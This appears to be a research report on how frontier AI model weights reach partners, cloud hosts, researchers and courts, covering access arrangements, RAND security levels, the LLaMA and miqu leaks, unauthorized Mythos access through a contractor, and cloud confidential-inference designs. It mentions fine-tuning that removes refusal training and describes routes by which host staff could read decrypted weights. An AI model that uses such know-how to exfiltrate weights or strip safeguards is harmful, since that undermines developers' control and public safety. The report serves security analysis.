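# How frontier AI model weights reach partners, buyers, governments and courts without a theft

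## What model weights are and what it means to be authorized to have them

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it responds to its input. Almost all current models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small processing units. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, it computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b) and passes the result to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights and biases when the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). The term "the weights" usually includes the biases.

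Weights are also expensive to produce. RAND (2024), a US research institute, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone who obtains the finished weights gets the result without paying for the training, so many developers of frontier models (the most capable models of their time) keep the weights to themselves and sell use of the model. Yet weights can leave a developer without theft. The developer may give them to researchers, store them with a cloud company, license them to an investor, or sell the whole company, weights included. Governments, regulators and courts may demand a copy of the weights or demand to inspect them.

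### How large the files are

The size of the files is roughly the number of weights times the number of bits that store each one. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the technical name for weights and biases together), according to its documentation page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would fill 5.6 terabytes. Moonshot AI trained the model to work in a 4-bit format, which reduces the size to about 1.4 terabytes, and the files it put online in July 2026 total 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026). Its successor also has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported its release for download in November.

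Companies that keep their weights private seldom publish the size of their models, but Elon Musk told investors that Grok 5, then in training at xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Its weights would take up 3 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter and 12 terabytes at 16 bits.

RAND said the large size of model weights helps defenders, because an organization can more easily notice or block the movement of terabytes than of a short document. This help is modest at the lower end of the size range, since 1.56 terabytes fits on one portable drive and takes about three and a half hours to send over a one-gigabit connection.

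### Why a copy matters more than use

Most users reach a frontier model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. The model runs on machines the developer controls or rents. The developer can log the requests, block some of them, and close an account.

A copy of the weights removes all of this. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model from the system around it, which may include filters that catch harmful requests and answers. Those filters are separate programs, so someone who copies the weights to another machine leaves them behind, along with the logs.

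Other safeguards are part of the weights themselves, because developers also train models to refuse certain requests. Anyone given a copy gets these safeguards too, but can remove them by fine-tuning the model, which here means training it further on examples of compliance. Developers who plan to publish weights have tried removing dangerous material before training, so that an abuser has less to recover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering withstood harmful fine-tuning ten times better than defenses added afterwards, though it may also weaken beneficial abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI similarly cut hacking data before releasing the model's weights. A developer that plans to run its model only behind its own filters has less need to remove such material, so its weights may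 be more dangerous if someone else obtains them.

The developer also cannot take a copy back. It can fix a flaw for everyone who uses the model through an API, but it cannot make the holders of separate copies install the fix. Download sites can delete a published model, but Bengio and colleagues point out that determined people will still find it where others have stored or reposted it. This evidence comes from models that anyone may download, and it applies only partly to a copy held by a single known company. The developer can sue that company or hold it to a promise to delete the copy, but cannot easily verify that no duplicate remains.

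To run a copy of the weights, the holder needs enough computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the arrangement of units and layers that the weights fit into. RAND judged neither to be much of an obstacle. It put the cost of computing at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) and thought that an attacker might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The hardware does exclude casual users. For Kimi K3, the documentation hosted by Dell lists only one compatible server type, built on Nvidia's B300 chips. A copy also becomes outdated. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen research methods. The weights give their holder a working model immediately, with no further research, while the methods can improve every model that the thief trains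 afterwards. The two overlap, because weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

### Four positions a recipient can be in

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model. It rents the machines the model runs on from a cloud company, the host, and has raised money from an investor. The host and the investor each have some claim on the model or some contact with it. Saying that both "have access to the weights" is imprecise, because the phrase can mean at least four different arrangements.

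The investment contract lets the investor build the model into its own products and ask for the weights if it needs them. Until the developer sends the files, the investor has a *license without a copy*, which is a contractual right to use or receive weights that are on somebody else's machines. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models are the best-known real example of an investor's contractual claim on a developer's technology. A thief who broke into the investor's network at this stage would find no weights there. That could change quickly, because the developer has already agreed to the transfer and only has to send the files.

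The host is in the reverse position, with a *copy without a license to use it*. The files are on disks it controls, but its contract allows it only to store them and run them for the developer. Published models can produce the same split. Willison reports that Kimi K3's license applies a revenue threshold to companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use. Until then, it can download the files but has no right to earn money from them. Encryption determines how useful the host's copy is to the host, or to someone who breaks into the host. If only the developer holds the keys and the hardware keeps the weights sealed even while the model runs (confidential computing), the host has the files but cannot read them.

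*API access* means using the model by sending it requests, without receiving the weights. An investor's employees might work this way for years under a contract that also entitles the investor to a copy of the weights. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API, which still counts as API access as long as the altered weights stay with the developer. A customer can also use the model's answers to train a second model, which is called distillation. The second model imitates the first, sometimes well, but doesn't have the original weights.

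Suppose the investor wants its own expert to check the model for dangerous abilities before putting in more money. The developer may offer *supervised inspection*, in which the expert studies the model's internals or confidential documents about it under conditions the developer controls, and no copy leaves. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that lets the expert study the signals inside the network without receiving the parameters. It also describes escorted reading rooms on the developer's premises for sensitive papers, and, for computer work, temporary accounts that expire automatically and records of every file opened. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "clean rooms" for digital environments, isolated physically or logically (by software, for example), where people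 can analyze sensitive information with less risk of exposure. Inspection can still leak information. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and parts of its architecture.

Writers on AI testing often sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, but these terms do not settle who has a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues use "white-box access" to mean full access to a model's internal signals and the ability to fine-tune it, which an interface may be able to provide without moving the weights. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI incidents, it means possession of the weights and of the records of how the developer made them. "Grey-box" is even less consistent, since it includes a partial view of the internals in the first paper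 but excludes them in the second, where it refers to logs and settings. A contract or statute that promises "white-box access" could therefore require a developer to send terabytes of files or only to open an interface.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* usefully defines access by what a party can reach rather than by its institutional role, since the same party may have different access at different times. The investor in the example has a license and API access today, but may have a supervised expert on site next month and a copy of the weights next year.

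### Three meanings of "authorized"

A recipient's position describes what it has, not whether it is *authorized* to have it. The word "authorized" covers three questions that can have different answers.

Authorization to have model weights involves three questions. The first is whether the developer consented. Consent is normally limited. For example, a host may be allowed to store the weights only in one region, for one purpose, until the contract ends. The second is whether the law permitted or required the transfer. The law can force a disclosure the developer opposes or forbid one it wants. The third is whether the recipient may pass the weights on, and to whom. A contract that doesn't address this leaves much room for dispute, because companies routinely share files with subsidiaries, contractors and their own cloud providers.

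The table applies the three questions to some hypothetical events in the life of the same developer, host and investor.

| Event | Did the developer consent? | Did the law allow or require it? | May the recipient pass the weights on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host stores and runs the weights under its contract | Yes | Allowed | No |
| A court orders the host to give a copy to an expert in a lawsuit, over the developer's objection | No | Required | Only as the order provides |
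| The developer sends a copy to the investor's foreign office without a permit that export law demands | Yes | Forbidden | The contract may say yes, but the law still applies |
| The investor, whose license covers its subsidiaries, copies the weights to one of them | Yes, in advance | Allowed | Within the group only |
| An engineer at the host, whose job includes handling the files, sends them to a friend | To the engineer's access, not to the sending | Forbidden | No |

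Only the last event looks like theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues address that kind of case in a footnote defining "without authorization". They write that the phrase applies to the acquisition or transfer itself, not to the credentials of the person behind it, so an insider with legitimate access who passes material to an unauthorized party acts without authorization. They wrote the definition for research methods, but it applies equally well to an insider who passes on weights. It does not settle the cases of the court order or the missing export permit, where consent and law disagree and someone must first decide which of them makes a party "unauthorized".

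### Attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OCs), by the size of the operation they can mount. OC1 is roughly one person with some security experience, a few days and up to $1,000. OC2 is a capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million. It also includes insiders, who have less money but start with access. OC4 corresponds to 100 specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and the resources of a state behind them. OC5 corresponds to 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion, an operation that only the most capable states can attempt, and only for their highest priorities.

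The five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to these classes. A system at SL1 can likely stop OC1 attackers, one at SL2 can likely stop most OC2 attackers, and so on through SL4. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND says only that SL5 could plausibly stop most OC5 operations, and in 2024 it judged that no organization could yet reach that level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the levels WSL1 to WSL5 when applied to weights, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research methods.

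Each level's requirements depend in part on RAND's list of 38 attack vectors, which are distinct methods that can help an attacker reach and remove weights. RAND assigned the measure against each method to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use it, then revised the results with experts. If the list omits a route, the requirements may omit the defense too, unless an expert thought of it. The public record gives some reason to look for omissions. RAND mentions one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, while Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. These statements can both be true if weights can leak through people who received them properly. Do lists of theft methods, especially RAND's, undercount the routes by which weights leave a developer with its consent or under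 a legal order? If so, would the missing routes call for protections that the existing lists do not already require?

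## Copies given to researchers and early customers that leaked

In a gated release, a developer gives a model's weights only to applicants or customers it has approved. Two language models released this way, Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as miqu, later leaked onto the internet. The image generator Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked after a gated release too.

### LLaMA

On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. Approved applicants received a download link.

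Meta's *LLaMA LICENSE AGREEMENT* limited recipients to non-commercial research and allowed Meta to end the license at any time. Recipients could not transfer or sublicense their rights, but they could "distribute" the software for non-commercial research if they included the license text. The agreement did not require them to keep the files secure or to delete them once the license ended. A researcher could arguably have passed a copy to a colleague without breaching the agreement, but posting the files for everyone, including commercial users, is much harder to defend.

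On March 3, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the anonymous message board 4chan. CyberScoop reported that several torrents soon offered them. People downloading a torrent also send pieces of the file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model.

The leaker sped up the spread by mistakenly leaving the download link Meta had sent them in one of the torrent's files. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn, found the link while waiting for the rest of the torrent to download. It still worked, and he published it. Meta disabled the link within two hours, but Presser needed only another 90 minutes to put a full copy on a Cloudflare storage service that doesn't charge for downloads.

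The four models totaled 235 gigabytes, according to *llama-dl*, the page for Presser's download script. That matches 118 billion parameters at 16 bits each. The script downloaded everything in 98 minutes, while the torrent took about six hours. By March 5, one user had reported running the largest model on a single graphics chip rented for $1.50 an hour.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, and it defended its release strategy as a balance of responsibility and openness. It also began asking websites to remove copies. In its *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), dated March 20, Meta asked GitHub to take down Presser's repository on copyright grounds, and GitHub applied the request to a network of 403 repositories, most of them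 copies of Presser's. His repository offered a script for fetching the weights from elsewhere, so removing it made them less convenient to download but did not affect the torrents.

In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They accepted that open models help research, but thought Meta should have expected the leak, given its "seemingly minimal protections". They also objected to how little LLaMA refused. They wrote that, unlike ChatGPT, it would write a note impersonating someone's son to ask for money. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what safeguards it had put on the copies, what it had done to track them since, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead.

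The license still restrained people who chose to follow it, though anyone else could work from the torrent. Stanford researchers built a variant called Alpaca and, as *Runaway LLaMA* reported, held back its weights while they discussed the matter with Meta. In July 2023 Meta released the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) reported in that announcement that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first version, but did not say how many it had granted.

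### miqu and Stable Diffusion

Around January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that users noticed the model used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French developer, and scored close to GPT-4 on one benchmark. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized", meaning a version stored with fewer bits per weight. The Decoder described early tests in which the model matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most cases.

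Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had built the model by retraining Llama 2 and had distributed it "quite openly" to selected customers. Mensch did not publicly demand that the copy be removed. He apparently commented on the Hugging Face page that the poster "might consider attribution", and the files were still there when VentureBeat published its article.

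Meta shared LLaMA with individual applicants, whereas Mistral shared its model with a company. An employee of that company leaked it, and Mistral may never have screened that person.

The evidence for a Stable Diffusion leak is thinner. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* described a first release to researchers, with Hugging Face hosting the weights for people with access, and promised a public release soon. The research terms were stricter than LLaMA's on redistribution, prohibiting recipients from distributing the weights, directly or indirectly, without the developers' explicit consent. *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced those terms with a license dated August 22 that lets anyone redistribute the model under certain conditions.

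The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI, reports that the model leaked on 4chan before its release date and that users there made pornographic fakes of celebrities with it. The entry is dated August 17, five days before the model's release under an open license. ActuIA, a French AI news site, also reported a leak before the public release. Neither names a leaker or cites confirmation from the developer, so an approved researcher is only a plausible source of the leak. If the reports are right, the leak made the model public only days early.

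### Use of Mythos through a contractor's access

A developer can offer API access instead of handing out copies, as the senators suggested to Meta. Outsiders may gain unauthorized access to an API too, but that gives them less than a copy of the weights would.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Because the model was unusually good at finding security flaws, the company offered it only to about 40 organizations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using it since the day of the announcement. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had taken from the AI training company Mercor,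 and guessed where the model was located online. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source provided screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cyberattacks.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, but not that the access had taken place. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the activity had reached its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers notable cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of them, a case of distillation, involved a model of the Mythos or Fable class. That is consistent with what the group reportedly said about avoiding cyberattacks, but it doesn't show how the group got in.

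These reports describe people sending requests to the model, and none describes anyone copying its weights, although headlines called this a leak. Once Anthropic found how the group was reaching the model, it could cut off access, and the group would have kept only the answers it had saved. Meta closed its leaker's link just as easily, but other people already had the files.

### Why screening did not hold

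Meta applied all its controls before the download, when it reviewed each applicant, required agreement to the license and sent a link. After that, its contract was only with the recipient, and the people who later took the files from the torrent had not agreed to the license. Better screening would reduce the number of careless or hostile recipients, but each approved recipient would still have a file that could be copied without the developer's knowledge.

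The number of people with access matters as much as how trustworthy they are. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access to Mythos, which made a leak nearly inevitable. Suppose that each person with access has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n people does so is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 4% for 40 people and 63% for 1,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real people are neither equally trustworthy nor independent, but the calculation shows why the risk is hard to judge from a list of 40 approved companies without knowing how many employees at each can reach the model.

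### Tracing a leaked copy

A watermark in model weights is a hidden pattern that lets the developer recognize them later as its own. If the developer puts a different pattern in each recipient's copy, the pattern becomes a fingerprint, which shows whose copy leaked. (Stable Diffusion's code also included an invisible watermark, but that one marked the images the model produced.)

LLaMA had a cruder means of tracing leaks. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had included a unique identifier, intended for tracking down leakers, in the leaked model. According to Presser, the identifying information was in the download link, and the leaker could have removed it before sharing the files. Presser expected Meta to find the leaker by comparing the link with its list of approved applicants, though this was a guess about Meta's records. Analytics India Magazine saw no sign of action by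 Meta in the first few days.

Mistral had watermarked the leaked copy and could say within days what kind of recipient had leaked it. Mensch did not explain, in the statement VentureBeat quoted, whether the company had identified the customer through the watermark or some other way. This kind of watermark identifies the organization that received the copy, but finding the employee depends on that organization's own records of who opened the files.

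A mark also has to survive changes people make to the weights. Within days of the miqu leak, someone converted the quantized files into an unquantized version, and users were expecting fine-tuned ones. Conversion and fine-tuning both change the stored numbers and might damage a pattern hidden in them.

Even a durable fingerprint is useful only if the developer sees the leaked copy. Meta and Mistral could see theirs because 4chan users posted the files publicly, but they would not have that opportunity if a recipient quietly sold the weights to a competitor or a foreign government. When a copy surfaces, the developer can sue the recipient or refuse to send it the next model, and recipients who know this may be more careful. These measures do not delete copies that people have already downloaded.

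### How far the cases apply to closed models

We may learn little from these leaks about closed frontier models, because the developers involved had much less to protect. Stability AI had already promised to publish Stable Diffusion. Meta published LLaMA's successor five months after announcing the original, and Mensch described miqu as an old model. A developer with such plans has little reason to spend heavily on guarding copies, and its recipients have little reason to think a leak will do harm.

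The models were also weak by current standards. Presser compared LLaMA to GPT-3 and defended the mirror partly by arguing that models were not yet dangerous, while conceding that they might become so within ten years. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The limited damage that followed the leaks of 2022 to 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a leak would do now.

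The reply is convincing about how often leaks happen, because three leaks from loosely guarded releases don't show how often a closed model would leak from a few business partners under negotiated contracts. It is much less convincing about what happens after a leak, since torrents and mirrors work the same way whatever the files contain. Even Kimi K3 would take only about 39 hours to download at the torrent speed Presser measured.

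The miqu case is the closest to the arrangements that closed developers make, since an employee of a business customer leaked the copy that the customer had received. The Mythos reports are evidence against the idea that a developer's own caution is enough. Anthropic had strong reasons to restrict that model, yet outsiders reportedly reached it through a contractor on the first day. However, they gained use of the model, not its weights, and a company may well guard stored weights more closely than its accounts.

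## Investors and cloud companies with rights to weights or copies of them

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models private, but both run those models at least partly on other companies' machines. Microsoft, Amazon and Google supply the machines, and each has invested in at least one of the two developers. The three cloud companies also compete with them. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) noted, when they released a study of these partnerships in January 2025, that all three develop their own AI models.

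### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models

Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019. Under an agreement the companies announced on October 28, 2025, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company, a stake then worth about $135 billion. It also has two sets of rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), which end on different dates (OpenAI, 2025).

Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products run through 2032 and include models made after artificial general intelligence (AGI), with "appropriate safety guardrails". AGI is loosely defined as the point at which AI matches people at most intellectual work. Microsoft's rights to "research IP", the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models, last through 2030 or until an independent expert panel verifies that OpenAI has reached AGI, whichever comes first.

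The announcement excludes model weights from research IP, along with model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models. This exclusion works in Microsoft's favor, because it keeps the weights out of the category that expires early. OpenAI added that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". It gave no separate end date for them, but a right to a model would be of little use without its weights, so the 2032 date presumably applies. If the panel verified AGI in 2028, for example, Microsoft would lose its right to OpenAI's confidential methods that year but keep its right to the weights for about four more years.

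The wording is less clear about models that OpenAI never releases. OpenAI counted "models intended for internal deployment or research only" as research IP, but in the next sentence excluded weights from research IP. If the exclusion covers only the weights of released models, Microsoft's right to an internal model would end by 2030. If it covers all weights, Microsoft could claim those of an internal model through 2032. The full contract may settle this, but the public summary does not. The ambiguity matters because a developer's most capable model is often unreleased.

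Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI also lets it pursue AGI alone or with others. If it uses OpenAI's IP to do so before anyone has declared AGI, its models must stay within limits on computing power. The companies did not publish the limits but described them as far above what developers were using to train leading models at the time.

On April 27, 2026, the companies amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft published the same list of terms. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can grant similar rights to other companies. The companies did not mention research IP, weights or the expert panel this time, and it is unclear how much of October's distinction still applies.

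### From a right to a copy

In October 2023, before a UK summit on AI safety, OpenAI published a statement saying that it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary and unreleased models "outside of OpenAI and our technology partner Microsoft", according to VentureBeat. Microsoft therefore received at least some weights, which its license alone does not prove. OpenAI did not explain whether Microsoft could open the files for its own purposes or only stored them to run the models.

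A month later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, described what would happen if OpenAI disappeared. The FTC staff report quotes him as saying "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation" and adding that Microsoft also had the people, the computing power and the data. He did not mention weights, but Microsoft could hardly have continued immediately without them.

Microsoft is no longer the only outside company with copies of OpenAI's weights. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed in summer 2025 to run services on Google's cloud. In February 2026, OpenAI made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents. OpenAI also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.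 Microsoft objected to the Amazon deal but did not sue, and the April amendment to its agreement with OpenAI allowed OpenAI to serve all its products on any cloud.

AWS's *Introducing India cross-Region inference for OpenAI GPT-5.6 models on Amazon Bedrock* describes two settings for customers in India. One sends their requests only to two AWS regions (groups of data centers) within the country, and the other sends them to AWS regions around the world. Running a model requires its weights, so for the first setting to work, Amazon must have working copies of GPT-5.6 in India.

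### Anthropic's three hosts

Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its main suppliers of computing. When Amazon invested another $4 billion in November 2024, AWS became Anthropic's "primary training partner", according to the FTC report, and Anthropic committed to using Amazon's chips to train and run future models. A developer that trains on rented machines has weights on them from the first day, including unfinished versions it may never release.

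Anthropic also sells its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that Mythos, the model that outsiders reportedly reached through a contractor, was available to approved organizations in a single region in Virginia. Anthropic's less restricted models are available in many more regions.

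Before June 2026, Microsoft customers could buy Claude through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models, but Anthropic ran it on its own infrastructure while Microsoft handled identity, billing and similar matters, according to an answer on Microsoft Q&A. Customers can still choose that arrangement, but since June they can also choose a version hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. For that version, Azure machines receive the request and do the computing (Tech Wire Asia, 2026), so the weights have to be on those machines.

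Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* makes clear that Anthropic operates the service even on Azure. Anthropic runs the software on Microsoft's hardware. The location of the copies of the weights is harder to establish. InfoQ (2026) cites a practitioner who found that a customer in Europe gets an address in Sweden, while the computing can happen anywhere in the world.

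Less is publicly known about Google. It has invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, according to press reports collected by FTC staff. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay about Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), argues that Claude's weights must be in many Google data centers because Claude is available in many Google Cloud regions. It makes the same argument about Amazon and Microsoft. The argument holds only where the cloud company's own machines run the model. When the essay appeared, Microsoft had just begun offering Claude through Foundry, and Microsoft said Anthropic still ran the model elsewhere. Since June 2026 the essay's conclusion has also been correct for Microsoft, at least for models on the Azure-hosted option. The essay's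 charge of non-compliance concerns an older version of the RSP. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the new version the most significant update so far.

### What a rival can learn without the files

FTC staff had access to contracts and internal documents from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They found that several partnerships between these companies gave the cloud company access to core technology, such as models, training methods and source code, sometimes with a right to test it or sell products based on it. One company described its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn how to build frontier models.

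Employees carried much of this knowledge between companies. At least one partnership let employees join teams at the other company and spend most of their working time there, and a company in the study called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about IP and technology. At least one cloud company could see the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The FTC removed the names from these passages, so readers can't tell which company did what, and the contracts have changed since.

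Google hosts rival developers' models and also supplies its own models to a rival, Apple. In January 2026 the two companies said in a joint statement that Apple would base its next generation of foundation models on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. They added that Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, would continue to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own server system. If a model derived from Gemini runs on Apple's servers, its weights are on those servers. The companies did not say there whether Google handed over the original Gemini weights or only a version made for Apple, or what Apple's engineers may do with them.

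### How a host runs a developer's model

To judge what a host can do with the weights, we need to know where they are at each stage and who can decrypt them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a careful way of running a model on a cloud company's machines (Pattern Labs is an AI security company). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key and puts the encrypted files in cloud storage. A key management service, which performs decryptions without giving out its own keys, locks the data key with a second key.
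2. The host starts a server, and a loading program copies the encrypted files onto it.
3. The program asks the key management service to unlock the data key. The server's hardware first signs a digest of the software it is running, and the service releases the data key only if the digest matches approved software.
4. The program decrypts the weights and moves them into the memory of the AI chips.
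5. The weights stay in the chips' memory while the model answers requests.

The weights have to be decrypted before the chip can use them, because it multiplies its inputs by the actual numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. A popular model runs on many servers day and night, so many chips have readable weights in memory at any moment. With confidential computing, the chip can receive the weights encrypted and decrypt them internally, which hides them from the rest of the server.

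The keys that decrypt the weights can be kept in several places. The easiest choice is the host's own key management service, in the developer's account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account could then find the encrypted files, edit the key's policy, and decrypt them. The developer can avoid this by running a key management service on its own machines, but then it has to build the service well and protect its connection to the host. The developer can also generate and keep the key inside the sealed environment where the model runs, which RAND requires at its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5.

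The host's employees have different kinds of access depending on their jobs. A technician in the building can touch the drives and chips. On an ordinary server, an administrator of the underlying system may be able to read the memory of running programs. Other staff can use the host's management tools to duplicate a server or change its security settings without logging in to it. Encrypting the weights in storage makes a stolen drive useless to the technician, but it protects much less against the administrator, who may be able to read the weights after the server decrypts them.

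### Amazon Bedrock's design

AWS has published more than most hosts about how it runs other companies' models. On Bedrock, each developer's models run in a separate deployment account that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Older documentation, quoted on AWS re:Post, said that developers uploaded their models to an "escrow account".

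This separation lets Bedrock's customers, such as banks, send confidential documents to Claude without giving Anthropic a chance to read them. It also keeps Anthropic out of the account where its weights run, so Anthropic has to rely on whatever logs, audits or promises AWS provides to know what happens to the weights.

AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* (December 2025) describes Mantle, the newer system that runs models on Bedrock. AWS says none of its employees can sign in to the machines, because it left out the usual tools for doing so. The system accepts only software updates with a valid signature. For the parts that handle model weights, security hardware also produces signed measurements that show whether the expected software is running.

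AWS calls this "zero operator access", but its promise covers only customer data, such as requests and answers. AWS lists no equivalent promise that its staff cannot reach the weights, although a ban on signing in would presumably protect both. The promise for customer data also has exceptions. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains that AWS keeps requests to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with exemptions for some customers, and that its staff may review requests that its software flags.

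Other statements from AWS do mention weights. In *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, AWS (2024) said that a host must be unable to access its customers' AI data, including model weights. It said that the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its rented servers, already met this standard, and that NCC Group, a security firm, had validated the design. AWS was then still planning to let customers send encrypted weights into AI chips, starting with its Trainium2 chips and Nvidia's Blackwell generation. More recently, AWS's security chief wrote in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle has "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights", but did not describe the protection.

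AWS has been less open about who holds the keys to the models that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. The closest public description, AWS's *Encryption of imported custom models*, covers models that customers import into Bedrock themselves. Bedrock encrypts these with keys that AWS owns, unless the customer chooses to manage the key. Developers as large as Anthropic and OpenAI may well have negotiated stricter terms.

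Mantle's design is a strong defense against a single dishonest employee. It is weaker against AWS itself, because AWS makes the Nitro hardware, runs the service and controls the updates. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the host builds the program that decrypts the weights, the developer cannot be sure it has no hidden way to reveal them. They suggest that both sides read the source code, and that the developer then build the program independently and compare the result with what the host is running. AWS does not say in its post on Mantle whether it lets developers do this. Anthropic operates the service on Azure, so it may have more control over the software there, but Microsoft still has the machines.

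### Whether more hosts mean more exposure

Each new host adds buildings, employees and software through which the weights could leak. By this reasoning, Anthropic takes a greater risk with three clouds than it would with one, and OpenAI's weights became less safe when they spread beyond Microsoft.

Large cloud companies are arguably much better at security than a young AI company. When VentureBeat interviewed Jason Clinton, Anthropic's security chief, in late 2023, Anthropic had roughly 300 employees. Clinton led a small team and spent almost half of the working day thinking about how to protect Claude's weights. AWS has protections that a company of that size could not easily match. It designs its own security hardware, and Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* describes the use of formal verification, or mathematical proof, to check the software that separates customers' programs. AWS says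 on its page about staff access that employees need time-limited approval for each layer of a data center they enter, and that no storage device leaves until AWS has wiped or destroyed it.

Storing weights with a more secure cloud company would reduce the risk of theft if the developer could move its only copy there, but usually the developer's own people and accounts can still reach the weights. Suppose that thieves have a 5% chance each year of getting the weights through the developer and a 1% chance through each large cloud, and that these risks are independent. (These figures are hypothetical, and no real ones are public.) Using three clouds would then raise the yearly chance of a theft from 5% to about 7.8% (1 − 0.95 × 0.99³), even though each cloud is safer than the developer.

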